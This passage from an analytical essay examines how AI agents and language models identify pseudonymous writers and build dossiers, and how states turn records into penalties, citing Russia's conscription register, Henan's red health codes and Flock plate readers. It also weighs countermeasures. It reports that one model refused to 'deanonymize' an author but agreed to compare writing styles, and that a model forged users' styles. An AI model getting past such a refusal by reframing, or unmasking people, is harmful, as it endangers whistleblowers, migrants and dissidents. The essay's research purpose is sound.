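Everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked their account to a LinkedIn page. The link was later removed, but these people had not been trying to hide their identity and may have mentioned their city, employer and university freely over many years. A worker complaining about a dangerous factory would have reason to leave all three out. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may therefore be too high.

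They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people, since there is no reason to expect a cautious system to make more mistakes about an average profile. Even if that is true, a name it produces may not usually be right. Suppose the agent faced 338 careful users and made the same 25 wrong guesses, but found only 50 people instead of 226. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, would fall from 90 to 67 per cent.

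Most of the tests also assume that the person sought is somewhere in the database. This is the problem of the culprit missing from the gallery, and in section 6.4 of their paper Lermen and colleagues examine it directly. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the database. Let *R* be recall, *W* the share of those matchable targets for whom the system names someone else, and *A* the share of unmatchable targets for whom it names anyone at all. Then

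precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*A*).

If a system has *R* at 50 per cent and both *W* and *A* at 2 per cent, 96 per cent of its answers are right when every target is in the database. That share falls to 71 per cent when one target in ten is there, and to 20 per cent when one in a hundred is. An investigator can lower *A* by raising the threshold, but the system will then usually miss more matches.

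Lermen and colleagues applied the formula to their Reddit data, adding 5,000 targets who had no match. They report that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system could keep 90 per cent precision and still find at least 9 per cent of those who did. The test is too small to support that claim. By their formula, such precision requires fewer than about one false identification per million targets without a match. A single mistake among the 5,000 would have cut the calculated precision to about 4 per cent, so the result depends on the system having made none. The test shows that the system can recognise some easy cases with few false alarms, but not how many innocent people an authority would accuse if it ran the system on millions of accounts.

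These are researchers' demonstrations. Lermen and colleagues list surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists among the possible uses, but they document no government doing it this way.

### Recognising a writer from a single text

The tests so far relied mainly on what people wrote about. *Stylometry* identifies people by how they write: the frequency of common words, the structure of sentences, habits of punctuation. Researchers long tested it on small groups, and one well-known series of competitions used about 100 authors. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), describes a method for tens of thousands of texts. It divides the texts into groups and asks a language model which one in each group is most likely to share an author with the anonymous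 text. The chosen texts go through further rounds until a short ranked list remains. The paper reports accuracy "well above chance" on anonymised reviews. That is a low bar, because a random guess among so many candidates would almost never be right.

Language models can also beat human experts at identifying who wrote a text. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) compared the two on short scientific texts whose possible authors all worked in closely related fields. Researchers picked the right author 11 per cent of the time, and the models did so 42 per cent of the time.

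In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave unpublished drafts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the author without being given a list of candidates, as she describes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Tom Chivers of the news site Semafor got the same result with part of a book he had published in 2019, which is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names. But the programmer Patrick Stevens, who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, reports in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that it reliably identified him.

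In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without providing web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. The strongest evidence comes from 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor who wrote them had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. On a sample of 2,000, giving it the conference's public list of reviewers raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 per cent.

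The reviewers had written under a promise of anonymity, which answers part of the objection to the Hacker News tests. But they were also published researchers with plenty of signed work online, which made them unusually easy to identify. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76 per cent of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and for none by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit it gave the correct username for 31 per cent of 1,258 recent comments. The figure was 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13 per cent for those with 1 to 50 posts, and 2 per cent for those who had been inactive.

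A person who rarely writes in public therefore still has considerable protection against this method, but how much also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, identified who wrote 17 per cent of the same Reddit comments. With more computing time to reason, Fable 5.2 improved its accuracy from 8 to 38 per cent on accounts it had only slight knowledge of. Rewriting a text with another AI model lowers the chance of recognition but does not remove it.

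The Reddit test recovered only a username, which may not lead to a legal name, from comments written in the user's normal style. The researchers did not test people who had opened a second account and were trying to sound different.

An investigator could usually tell which answers to trust. When Fable 5.2 reported confidence of at least 25 per cent, it was right 87 per cent of the time, and only 0.3 per cent of all its answers were wrong names given with at least 80 per cent confidence. But the same knowledge makes forgery easier. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum, then gave the imitations back to it as anonymous texts. For 74 of the 166 users it knew best and could already identify, it attributed at least one fake to the person imitated. Someone could use such fakes to incriminate that person,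 so a match in writing style is poor evidence without other support.

### Starting from a name

An authority that already knows someone's name may want to find out what else that person has done. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that compiles a dossier on a named person from public online sources. It worked out one volunteer's home address from a family email domain that contained an abbreviated street name and number. In another case, it compared the dates of two relationships and exposed an affair that the volunteer had thought well hidden.

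*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, compares the agent with three professional investigators on 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators scored 55 per cent at an average cost of $284 per volunteer. The agent reached the same score for $16, about one-eighteenth of the cost, and with more time it scored 78 per cent for $70. The sample was small, and the investigators could not interview neighbours or visit anyone's home, as they might in an ordinary case.

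Of the 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full, 97 per cent found at least one error, although they rated the overall accuracy at 8.2 out of 10. Some errors were harmless, such as mistaking a family cat's Facebook account for that of the volunteer's sister. Another dossier contained a false claim that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. An employer reading that claim among pages of correct information would have had little reason to doubt it.

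## From identification to automatic penalties

An accurate dossier stops someone from travelling, working or protesting only when somebody acts on it. To penalise millions of people, an authority needs databases it can link, staff or software to interpret them, a rule that triggers a penalty, and a service it can withhold. None of this requires advanced AI. Russia's conscription register and the health codes used against bank depositors in China's Henan province both relied mainly on ordinary databases.

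### How a record becomes a penalty

Suppose a man ignores an order to report for military service. The enlistment office knows that he stayed away, but the border guards don't unless the two agencies share data. If they share it, a clerk or a program must confirm that both records are about the same man and that he had no valid excuse, such as a hospital stay. A rule then bans him from leaving the country because he missed the appointment. The ban takes effect when a guard turns him back at the border.

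Any step can go wrong. The man's address may be years out of date, or he may share a name and birthday with someone else. One agency may cancel a ban while another keeps enforcing it, and a court may suspend the penalty during an appeal. Officials also falsify records. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that local officials hide incidents when their superiors demand stability and inflate threats when their superiors demand vigilance.

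They also point out that checking alerts by hand is slow, while acting on them unchecked leads to more mistakes. If a system produces 10,000 alerts a day and 100 reviewers can each check 50, the backlog grows by 5,000 a day and reaches 150,000 in a month. If the authority dropped the checks and 2 per cent of the alerts were wrong, it would penalise 200 people a day by mistake. Simple rules suffer less from this problem because they rely on recorded facts, such as whether a man kept an appointment, rather than guesses about whether he will join a protest.

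Flock Safety, a private company that runs number-plate readers in the United States, scans 20 billion vehicles a month, searches the results for matches and sends armed officers alerts with directions within seconds, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. An officer still has to make the stop, and has little time to check whether the alert is right. One man, named Upchurch, reached a $35,000 settlement with the officer who arrested him, in a case where the judge reportedly said that Flock had made a mistake.

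### The cost of watching

In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated how much it costs to track a suspect. They assumed an FBI agent costs $50 an hour and that following a car secretly takes five agents in five cars, so that one can always take over when the target turns.

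| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone company, most expensive | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone company, cheapest | $30 | $0.04 |

The GPS tracker was 770 times cheaper than the five cars because agents only had to install and remove it. Tracking through the cheapest phone company was about 6,000 times cheaper than using the cars. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost at least tenfold. They admitted the number was somewhat arbitrary.

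Their figures cover only the collection of locations, which somebody still had to interpret. At the same hourly rate, an agent who spent one working day reading a month of one person's movements would cost $400, or 13 times the cheapest phone company's bill. When collection is this cheap, most of the expense is interpretation, which AI can now do. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes American police searching footage from thousands of cameras for a particular car or item of clothing, without paying officers to watch it all.

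Interpreting text is also cheap enough that a large government could afford to do it for 100 million people. The AI agent that searched the web for the people behind pseudonymous accounts cost $1 to $4 a search, so running it on 100 million profiles would cost $100 million to $400 million. Another agent compiled fuller dossiers on named volunteers for $16 to $70 each, which would come to $1.6 billion to $7 billion for 100 million people.

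But the calculation leaves out private records, updates and errors. The agents worked from public web pages, and a government that wanted phone, bank or medical records would have to buy them, demand them or persuade another agency to share them. Profiles go out of date, and refreshing the cheapest ones monthly would cost $1.2 billion to $4.8 billion a year. At the error rate in the largest test of the web-searching agent, 100 million searches would produce about 7 million wrong names, although the rate could be quite different for people who write little online.

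Checking the profiles could cost more than producing them. If a person spent ten minutes on each one, 100 million profiles would take nearly 17 million hours, a year's work for more than 8,000 full-time staff. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $830 million. An authority would probably check only the few profiles that interested it, and checking 1 per cent would cost $8.3 million. A government that can cheaply profile everyone therefore still has to choose whom to pursue, unless the penalties are automatic too.

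### Buying data in the United States

Companies already hold much of the data such a system would need. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location history. Because the case concerned data the government had demanded, some agencies concluded that they could still buy similar data without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden about location data from phone apps that it bought from brokers.

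Agencies also buy call records. According to Crow's Nest, 404 Media reported in November 2026 on an internal ICE document showing that the immigration agency had paid AT&T millions of dollars for phone records. Call records can reveal a person's relatives, employer and lawyer even if nobody recorded the conversations. An agency that buys them gets years of history about people it had no reason to watch at the time.

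Police sometimes do not need to pay for access. Crow's Nest also lists a report that police in Arizona ran 110,000 searches of Flock's plate-reader database without contracts. Cheap access helps anyone with a login, including officers with private motives. In Florida, prosecutors charged a former sheriff's deputy who had allegedly run 381 database queries to stalk a woman.

Purchased data still has gaps. For example, a broker's file may identify a phone without naming its owner. Owning the data also doesn't give an agency the power to punish anyone. ICE, however, can detain and deport people, so a phone record that leads to an address is far more dangerous to an undocumented migrant than to most citizens.

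### Russia's conscription register

Russia drafts men aged 18 to 30 for a year of compulsory service, and in wartime it can also mobilise reservists. When it did so in autumn 2022, men who wanted to avoid the war could leave the country or ignore the summons. Ignoring it was not a crime and carried a maximum fine of 3,000 roubles, then about $50, as Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) explains. Hundreds of thousands of people left Russia within weeks.

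Enlistment offices also struggled to deliver the summons. Maxim Loktev, Moscow's chief enlistment officer, said conscripts failed to report mainly because they did not live at their registered addresses, according to Meduza's *Moscow chief draft officer says authorities using facial recognition cameras* (2023). Somebody had to find the man and hand him the paper summons, or give it to an adult relative who agreed to take it.

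Russia changed the law in 2023 so that officials no longer had to find a man to serve him a conscription summons. *4.3.3. Delivery of conscription summonses*, published by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), sets out the timetable. A man may not leave Russia from the day an enlistment office enters his summons in an electronic register. After seven days, the law treats the summons as delivered. If he has not appeared within 20 days of the date on the summons, he may not drive, borrow money, register property or vehicles, or register as an entrepreneur. The maximum fine has also risen tenfold, to 30,000 roubles.

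The register records a man's missed appointment even if nobody knows where he is. In the earlier model of compliance, the chance of detection, *p*, is therefore close to one for any man whose record is correct. The penalty, *F*, depends on how much he needs to travel, drive, borrow or sell a flat. He can end the restrictions by appearing at the enlistment office, where he may be drafted.

At first, much of this was not in use. By the end of October 2025, enlistment offices had sent electronic summonses in at least 20 regions, but Artyom Klyga, a lawyer with the Movement of Conscientious Objectors, knew of only one restriction being enforced, the ban on leaving the country. Some men with a summons still left freely because border control could not see it. An activist also claimed that hackers had disabled the draft database for several months, according to Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system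 will become year-round starting January 1* (2025).

Enforcement increased in 2026. Conscription became year-round in January, so a summons could arrive at any time, and even a request to update personal details led to a travel ban. In March, more men told lawyers that officials had refused them a driving licence or a property transfer, according to Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026). That month, a man in Kaliningrad became the first person known to face all the restrictions at once.

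Even so, Klyga said in *Риск перестал быть теоретическим* (RFE/RL's Sibir.Realii, 2026) that by July he was seeing only about five to seven exit bans a month. He thought the border service, the tax authority and other agencies were not yet exchanging data reliably. One conscript under restrictions was still able to register as self-employed and kept driving a taxi. Daria Berg of Idite Lesom ("Get Lost"), a group that helps men avoid the war, found that officials were enforcing some restrictions, while others existed only as entries in the register.

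Idite Lesom's own cases suggest that the border tightened abruptly in August 2026. *In Russia, conscripts are increasingly not allowed to leave the country* gives its counts of conscripts who tried to leave directly from Russia:

| Period | Attempts | Left | Turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 August | 50 | 41 | 9 |
| 19 to 31 August | 23 | 9 | 14 |

Overall, 50 of the 73 got out, but the share turned back rose from 18 to 61 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, but a change in who contacted the group might. Idite Lesom warns that its figures do not represent all conscripts, since men who expect trouble are more likely to ask for help.

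In several of those cases, poor coordination meant that records did not match, which stopped two men at the border and let a third leave. One man checked the register before a flight to Armenia and found no ban, but border guards refused to let him through. The ban appeared in the register minutes later. An enlistment office lifted another man's ban, yet guards stopped him again two days later because their own system still showed it. The third man crossed into Kazakhstan even though the register listed him as banned from leaving.

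Men had also used Belarus to get around Russian border control. In April 2026, Belarusian border authorities said they would stop Russians under travel bans, according to The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026). Of the 11 later attempts known to Idite Lesom, four succeeded. An exit route can therefore close when a neighbouring government agrees to check the same list.

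The threat of restrictions can make people comply even when the restrictions may not apply to them. Vitaly, a man from Khabarovsk whose poor eyesight had kept him out of the army, received an electronic summons to confirm his details. It warned of restrictions after 20 days, so he went. Klyga said that the law did not provide for exit bans on reservists who had military papers, and he knew of none who had faced the other restrictions. But in September, УНН's *У росії почали обмежувати виїзд запасників за кордон за рішенням військкоматів* (2026) reported that a 24-year-old reservist could not leave Russia because the register listed the wrong status for his summons.

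Some men still evade the draft, and the state is still trying to stop them. Meduza's *Emigration requests to Russian rights group Kovcheg jump 6.3 times in August* (2026) reports that the support bot of Kovcheg, a group that helps Russian emigrants, received 6.3 times as many questions about leaving in the first 20 days of August as in all of May. The questions don't show how many men left, but many evidently still thought they could. Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) reports that Interior Ministry documents in October indicated that officials might refuse passport applications from men of draft age without military papers.

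The register has not replaced older methods. Police in Penza rounded up men in June 2026, and officials pressed some of them to sign army contracts. Russia called up about 295,000 conscripts in 2025, but it had raised the upper age limit from 27 to 30 and tightened medical exemptions, so the total does not show how many men were conscripted because of the register.

### Moscow's cameras

A man who stays in Russia and does without a car or a loan can still ignore the register, but in Moscow he also has to avoid the cameras. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports that in about a month police detained at least seven men whom the city's face recognition system had flagged. Loktev said the following year that officials were using the cameras to find out where conscripts lived, which dealt with outdated addresses.

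In an AFP report published in the Kyiv Post in June 2026, a young bank worker said he had avoided the metro for weeks because of the cameras. He took it one evening in late 2024 because traffic was heavy, and two officers detained him at the next station. Within three days he was in a military unit. The state did not have to catch a DJ described in the same report. He could not get a driving licence or passport without military papers, and he eventually gave in and served.

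Legal challenges now offer less protection from the draft. A draft decision used to lapse after about three months, so a man could delay until the campaign ended and the process began again. The decision now lasts a year, and under a law announced in 2026, an appeal will no longer automatically stop the army from sending him to a unit.

Appealing against conscription can make a man easier to catch. Oleg Filatchev, who heads the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia, said that enlistment offices mark men who challenge their draft in court as though they were evaders. Police detained a 19-year-old client of his in the metro in October 2025 and took him to a centre that was reportedly holding about 20 others in similar circumstances, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). If Filatchev is right, the system identified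 his client correctly, and a more accurate face search would not have helped him. There is no reliable count of men detained through the cameras.

### Henan's red health codes

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to enter public places or use transport. A green code let them in, while a red one meant they might be infected and had to quarantine. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and in June many of them found their codes had turned red.

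Several depositors told Luo (2022) that their health codes were green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main station. An official investigation found that Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, two senior officials in the city's epidemic command centre, had decided on the red codes. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that two other officials and a deputy manager at a city data company carried out the decision. They gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had scanned a code after arriving in Henan and 871 were outside the province.

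Five people could do this because the banks already had customer lists, nearly everyone carried the app, and staff at stations and shops turned away anyone with a red code without asking why. The officials treated having an account at one of the banks as enough reason to turn someone's code red, so they needed neither face recognition nor a prediction of who would protest. This also penalised people who might only have wanted to visit a branch. One depositor said the codes of four relatives in her household had also turned red, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. The investigators did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data.

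The penalty was hard to justify, and depositors who had not been near an infected person could easily notice it, compare their codes and tell journalists. The woman's code and those of her relatives turned green again on the day the story received wide coverage. Feng lost his posts, Zhang was demoted, and the other three received lesser punishments. Publicity worked because the officials had broken the rules for health codes and embarrassed their superiors. Publicity would have been a weaker defence against a restriction that national law allowed.

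The punishments did not end the practice permanently. About three weeks later, depositors again reported red codes, and many said theirs turned green as soon as they called a city hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). Some may have given up the journey, but nobody knows how many.

Despite the red codes, hundreds of depositors reached Zhengzhou and protested outside a branch of the central bank on 10 July. Police forced them onto buses, and men in plain clothes beat some of them, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China banks to repay some customers after mass protests* (2022). The next day the provincial regulator promised to start repaying customers with deposits of up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,400. Anastasopoulos and Lian count the red codes among the failures that fed public anger at China's pandemic controls. Without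 the codes, the July protest might have been larger or happened a month earlier.

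## What still works against identification

Precautions against identification help people whose names the authorities do not yet have, such as someone in a crowd, the driver of a passing car or the writer of an unsigned complaint. A mask would not have helped the bank depositors in Henan, because officials there started from a list of customers. Some precautions stop a camera or network from recording the person, while others leave a record that software cannot easily match to a name.

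### Masks and mask bans

In 2020 NIST tested face recognition on photographs with digitally drawn masks, comparing them with unmasked pictures of the same people. The best algorithms missed about 5 per cent of true matches, up from about 0.3 per cent without masks. Many otherwise competent ones missed between 20 and 50 per cent. The tests were one-to-one checks using good photographs, and developers have since trained software on masked faces. A mask therefore offers modest protection against a good camera and more against poor street footage.

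Police can still track a masked person by clothes or gait until the person's face is visible. Governments can also ban the mask. New York did so in 1845, after disguised tenant farmers attacked their landlords' agents, and repealed the law only in 2020, during the pandemic. Hong Kong banned face coverings at protests in October 2019, with a penalty of up to a year in prison, and less than a year later required masks in public because of Covid-19. In England and Wales, police can order people to remove face coverings wherever a senior officer has authorised it.

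A mask ban, like the Black Act's penalty for entering the woods in disguise, lets police arrest someone for hiding without first proving what that person was hiding. Masks cost almost nothing, so most of the burden of wearing one comes from the law.

### Patterns on cars and clothes

An adversarial pattern is an image computed to make recognition software fail. Bill Swearingen, whose brand noRecognition puts such patterns on clothing, built a system that generated patterns, tested them against detection software and adjusted them over 31 million attempts. He then wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one and drove it past a live Flock plate reader. According to the security company Bitdefender, the reader's detection software logged nothing, although its camera recorded the car and anyone watching the video would have seen it.

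A later test with the car channel Donut Media was less successful. Flock's software was over 90 per cent confident that an unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said it saves a photograph only when its confidence is above 75 per cent. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, apparently because it also uses details such as the wheels and heat. Carscoops (2026) reported in September that the camera missed the car only after the team had covered the windows too. Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) links to a November report of a Las Vegas test that had the same result and may be the same one. Few people would drive a car covered like this, and any officer could easily spot it.

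Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested a printed border that surrounds the plate without covering any of it. It cost under $100, and AI coding assistants wrote all the software. With the border, an open-source plate reader made 49 per cent fewer correct readings overall and 60 per cent fewer in full sun. At night with a camera flash, correct readings rose by 35 per cent, probably because the border helped the software find the brightly reflecting plate. The researchers designed the border with full access to the plate reader's internal settings and did not test it on commercial systems, so it might not work against Flock's.

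Even halving the readings protects a driver only briefly. Suppose a camera normally reads a plate 90 per cent of the time and the border cuts that to 45 per cent. If the readings are independent, a car that passes five cameras still has a 95 per cent chance of being read at least once. The border can also harm other people, because a second version made the reader report a false number, chosen in advance, in 14 per cent of images, and police might stop the owner of that number.

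Flock can track a car without reading its plate, as Schneier (2026) pointed out in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*. A reader's comment on that piece lists decals, roof racks and temporary tags as identifying features, and a loud pattern could identify a car just as well. Drivers also face a legal risk. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal in Texas, but a plate sticker that fools the cameras could mean jail in Florida, according to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025).

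Other people attack the camera network. *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* (Tom's Guide) describes clothes that the designer Kate Rose printed with imitation number plates to confuse plate readers. They don't hide the wearer. Vandals have sawn down, painted, stolen or shot at Flock cameras in at least 36 states, according to NPR's count in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (OPB, 2026). A broken camera protects every driver who passes, including car thieves, until somebody replaces it, and the vandal risks prosecution.

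### Altered photographs and the problem of storage

The tools Fawkes and LowKey slightly change the pixels of a photograph before its owner posts it online. Face recognition software that collects the picture should then learn misleading features and fail to recognise the person in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a security camera. People downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested the photo-altering tools Fawkes and LowKey on pictures of 530 celebrities. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a recognition model published the following March. LowKey, released in January 2021, failed against a system built on an image model that OpenAI released that month. The operator of a face search doesn't have to wait for better models. The researchers ran the public tools on other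 people's photographs and used the results to train software to recognize faces despite the changes and to detect altered pictures almost perfectly.

Once somebody has copied a protected photograph, its owner cannot update the protection on that copy. The protection has to defeat every later recognition system, while the operator needs only one system that works. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that photo-protection tools can leave people worse off, because someone who trusts them may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

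A disguise worn in front of the camera may give the person hiding an advantage, because the operator has to commit to a system first and the person can then adapt to it. That advantage lasts only if the footage is deleted. If police keep video of a patterned car, they can search it again later with newer software. A disguise therefore has to work for as long as the authority stores the recording, so a rule requiring quick deletion helps even people who take precautions.

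### Disguised writing

Deleting old posts does not remove what existing AI models have already learned from them, but a writer can ask an AI model to rewrite new text. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make their style less identifiable while preserving their meaning, then asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 to name the authors. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) compared simple paraphrasing of news articles with guided rewriting, in which a program first identifies the writing habits that reveal the author.

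| Text and rewriting method | Identified before | Identified after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | Desai and colleagues |
| Reddit comments, Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% | Desai and colleagues |
| Unpublished peer reviews, both models | about 41% | about 15% | Desai and colleagues |
| News articles, simple paraphrase | 15.6% | 3.5% | *Assessing Deanonymization Risks* |
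| News articles, guided rewriting | 15.6% | 1.2% | *Assessing Deanonymization Risks* |

For the news articles, an author counted as identified if they were among the system's top three guesses. Rewriting protected authors much less when the investigator already had a suspect, as an employer with three suspects for a leaked memo would. The system then had to decide whether that person wrote an article, and its score (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.83 to only 0.76 after a simple paraphrase. Guided rewriting cut it to 0.56, close to what guessing would score.

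These results probably overstate how well rewriting prevents identification. The news test used a model from April 2025, and Desai and colleagues did not try their rewritten texts on the more accurate Claude Fable 5.2.

Changing a text's style also leaves in facts that can identify the person. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested a system for obscuring such facts on 53 interviews whose speakers a web-searching agent had already identified. The system uses a similar agent to find revealing details and replaces them with vaguer ones. After ordinary removal of names, agents still identified 26 to 40 of the speakers, depending on the model, compared with zero to seven after the system had edited the interviews.

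The treated interviews kept 72 to 76 per cent of the information the researchers wanted to preserve. A whistleblower may need what was lost, since the date and place that identify the writer may also let an inspector check the complaint. Sending the text to an AI company creates another copy that somebody could demand, but the treatment worked about as well with models people can run on their own computers.

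Governments could get around disguised writing by making platforms verify users' real names. A court could then order the platform to identify the writer, however well the text was disguised, unless the identity check withheld the name from the platform. Crow's Nest lists a report that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called for a ban on online anonymity.

### Phones, messages and cash

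Leaving a phone at home keeps a journey out of the mobile network's records. The traveller also goes without the phone's maps, tickets and emergency calls, and in China during the pandemic would have been unable to show a health code. Other devices, including the traveller's car, may still record the trip. General Motors agreed to pay $220 million to settle allegations that it had sold drivers' location data, according to a report listed by Crow's Nest.

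End-to-end encryption defeats interception by scrambling a message so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt it. It takes users little effort because popular apps do it automatically. But it does not necessarily hide who is talking to whom, and police can still seize an unlocked phone or recruit a group member as an informant. How much a company can reveal depends on what data it keeps. When US prosecutors demanded data from the messaging service Signal in 2021, it could supply only the dates when accounts were created and last connected.

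Backups are often easier to reach than encrypted messages. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data covered by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that end-to-end encrypts iCloud backups, photographs and notes. Apple withdrew the setting from new British users rather than build a way to access the data. iMessage stayed end-to-end encrypted, but a standard iCloud backup can contain the key to a user's stored messages, and Apple can open that backup if the law requires it to. In November 2026 a tribunal ordered the government to disclose the secret notice, as Crow's Nest reported. British users can still choose other encrypted services, but they now have to look for them.

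Cash keeps a purchase out of the bank's records, though the withdrawal record and the shop's camera may still place the buyer nearby. It doesn't work for most online shopping, and carrying it risks theft. Governments restrict large payments more than small ones. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The European Union will ban cash payments of more than €10,000 in business transactions from July 2027.

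### Rare precautions and careless contacts

A precaution that few people take can draw attention to those who take it. When German police arrested the sociologist Andrej Holm in 2007 on suspicion of links to a militant group, prosecutors treated the fact that he left his phone at home before meetings as a sign of conspiracy. They later dropped the case. In 2013 a Harvard student sent a hoax bomb threat through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. Investigators found him by checking who had recently used Tor on the university's network.

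The usual reply is that a precaution hides people better when many others take it too. Suppose 50 strike organisers leave their phones at home for a meeting and 200 other residents happen to do the same. The authority has 250 suspects, and one in five is an organiser. If 100,000 other residents leave their phones at home, only about one suspect in 2,000 is an organiser. If an agent spends a day on each suspect, at $400 a day, the cost of investigating everyone rises from $100,000 to about $40 million.

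AI weakens that cover. At $16 to $70 each, automated dossiers on the same 100,000 people would cost $1.6 million to $7 million. The dossiers would not show who attended the meeting, but investigators could use them to decide whom to question first.

People can also help others stay anonymous without meaning to. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 recent peer reviews, of which a commercial detector flagged 770 as written by AI. The models they tested could identify the reviewer for only 1 to 4 per cent of those 770. Most of these reviewers were probably using AI to save time rather than to hide. So many people now write this way that AI prose alone is no longer a sign that somebody has something to hide.

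Most people are protected if identifying searches are too expensive to run on everyone, though higher costs do little for someone an authority is already determined to find. Platforms can help by limiting bulk downloads of posts, as Lermen and colleagues suggest. They doubt that AI companies can block the searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks* found that a model would often refuse to "deanonymize" the author of an article but agree to compare the article's style with that of known writers.

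Any member of a group can also expose the others, so the risk grows with the group's size. If each member has an independent 2 per cent chance of making a revealing mistake in a month, a group of 30 has a 45 per cent chance of at least one mistake that month and a 97 per cent chance over six months. Strong encryption does not prevent such mistakes. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which the national security adviser had accidentally added a journalist. Smaller groups are safer, but a labour strike or a protest needs many people.

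### Naming masked officials

The public can use the same tools on officials. In August 2025 Politico reported that the activist Dominick Skinner and volunteers had named at least 20 American immigration officers filmed wearing masks. They used AI to reconstruct the hidden part of each face, then ran a face search on the result. Leaks can expose far more people at once. Crow's Nest lists a report from November 2026 that hackers had breached 41,000 personnel files at the Department of Homeland Security and released contact details for ICE staff.

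An AI reconstruction of a masked face is a guess about the covered part. After an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people online shared AI images of his supposed face under someone else's name, and strangers harassed at least two men with that name. Reporters identified the officer from court records of an earlier incident.

Naming an officer helps a victim sue or complain, and it may make colleagues consider their own exposure. It also lets people threaten officers' families. But the public cannot freeze an officer's bank account or stop him at a border, so being named leads to a serious penalty only if a court, an employer or a government acts. Immigration officials have cited the risk of exposure as a reason for wearing masks. In response, California banned most officers, including federal agents, from wearing masks on duty in 2025, and the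 federal government sued to stop the ban.

### Who can keep it up

Hiding one act is much easier than staying hidden for years. A person who writes little in public, sends one carefully edited tip and never uses the account again has a good chance of staying anonymous, at least while the evidence is hard to search. The same precautions are unlikely to protect a well-known writer, because models can already recognize the writer's style. Journalists and large campaign groups can pay for technical help and train their sources, but most workers and migrants cannot.

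Daily life makes long-term hiding difficult. A delivery driver needs a phone and a vehicle, and a parent has to be reachable by the school. The Moscow bank worker who avoided the metro for weeks ended up in the army after a single journey. People with the most to fear are often least able to keep up their precautions, because they still have to travel to work, collect wages and see a doctor under their own names.

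## Employers, shops and online platforms

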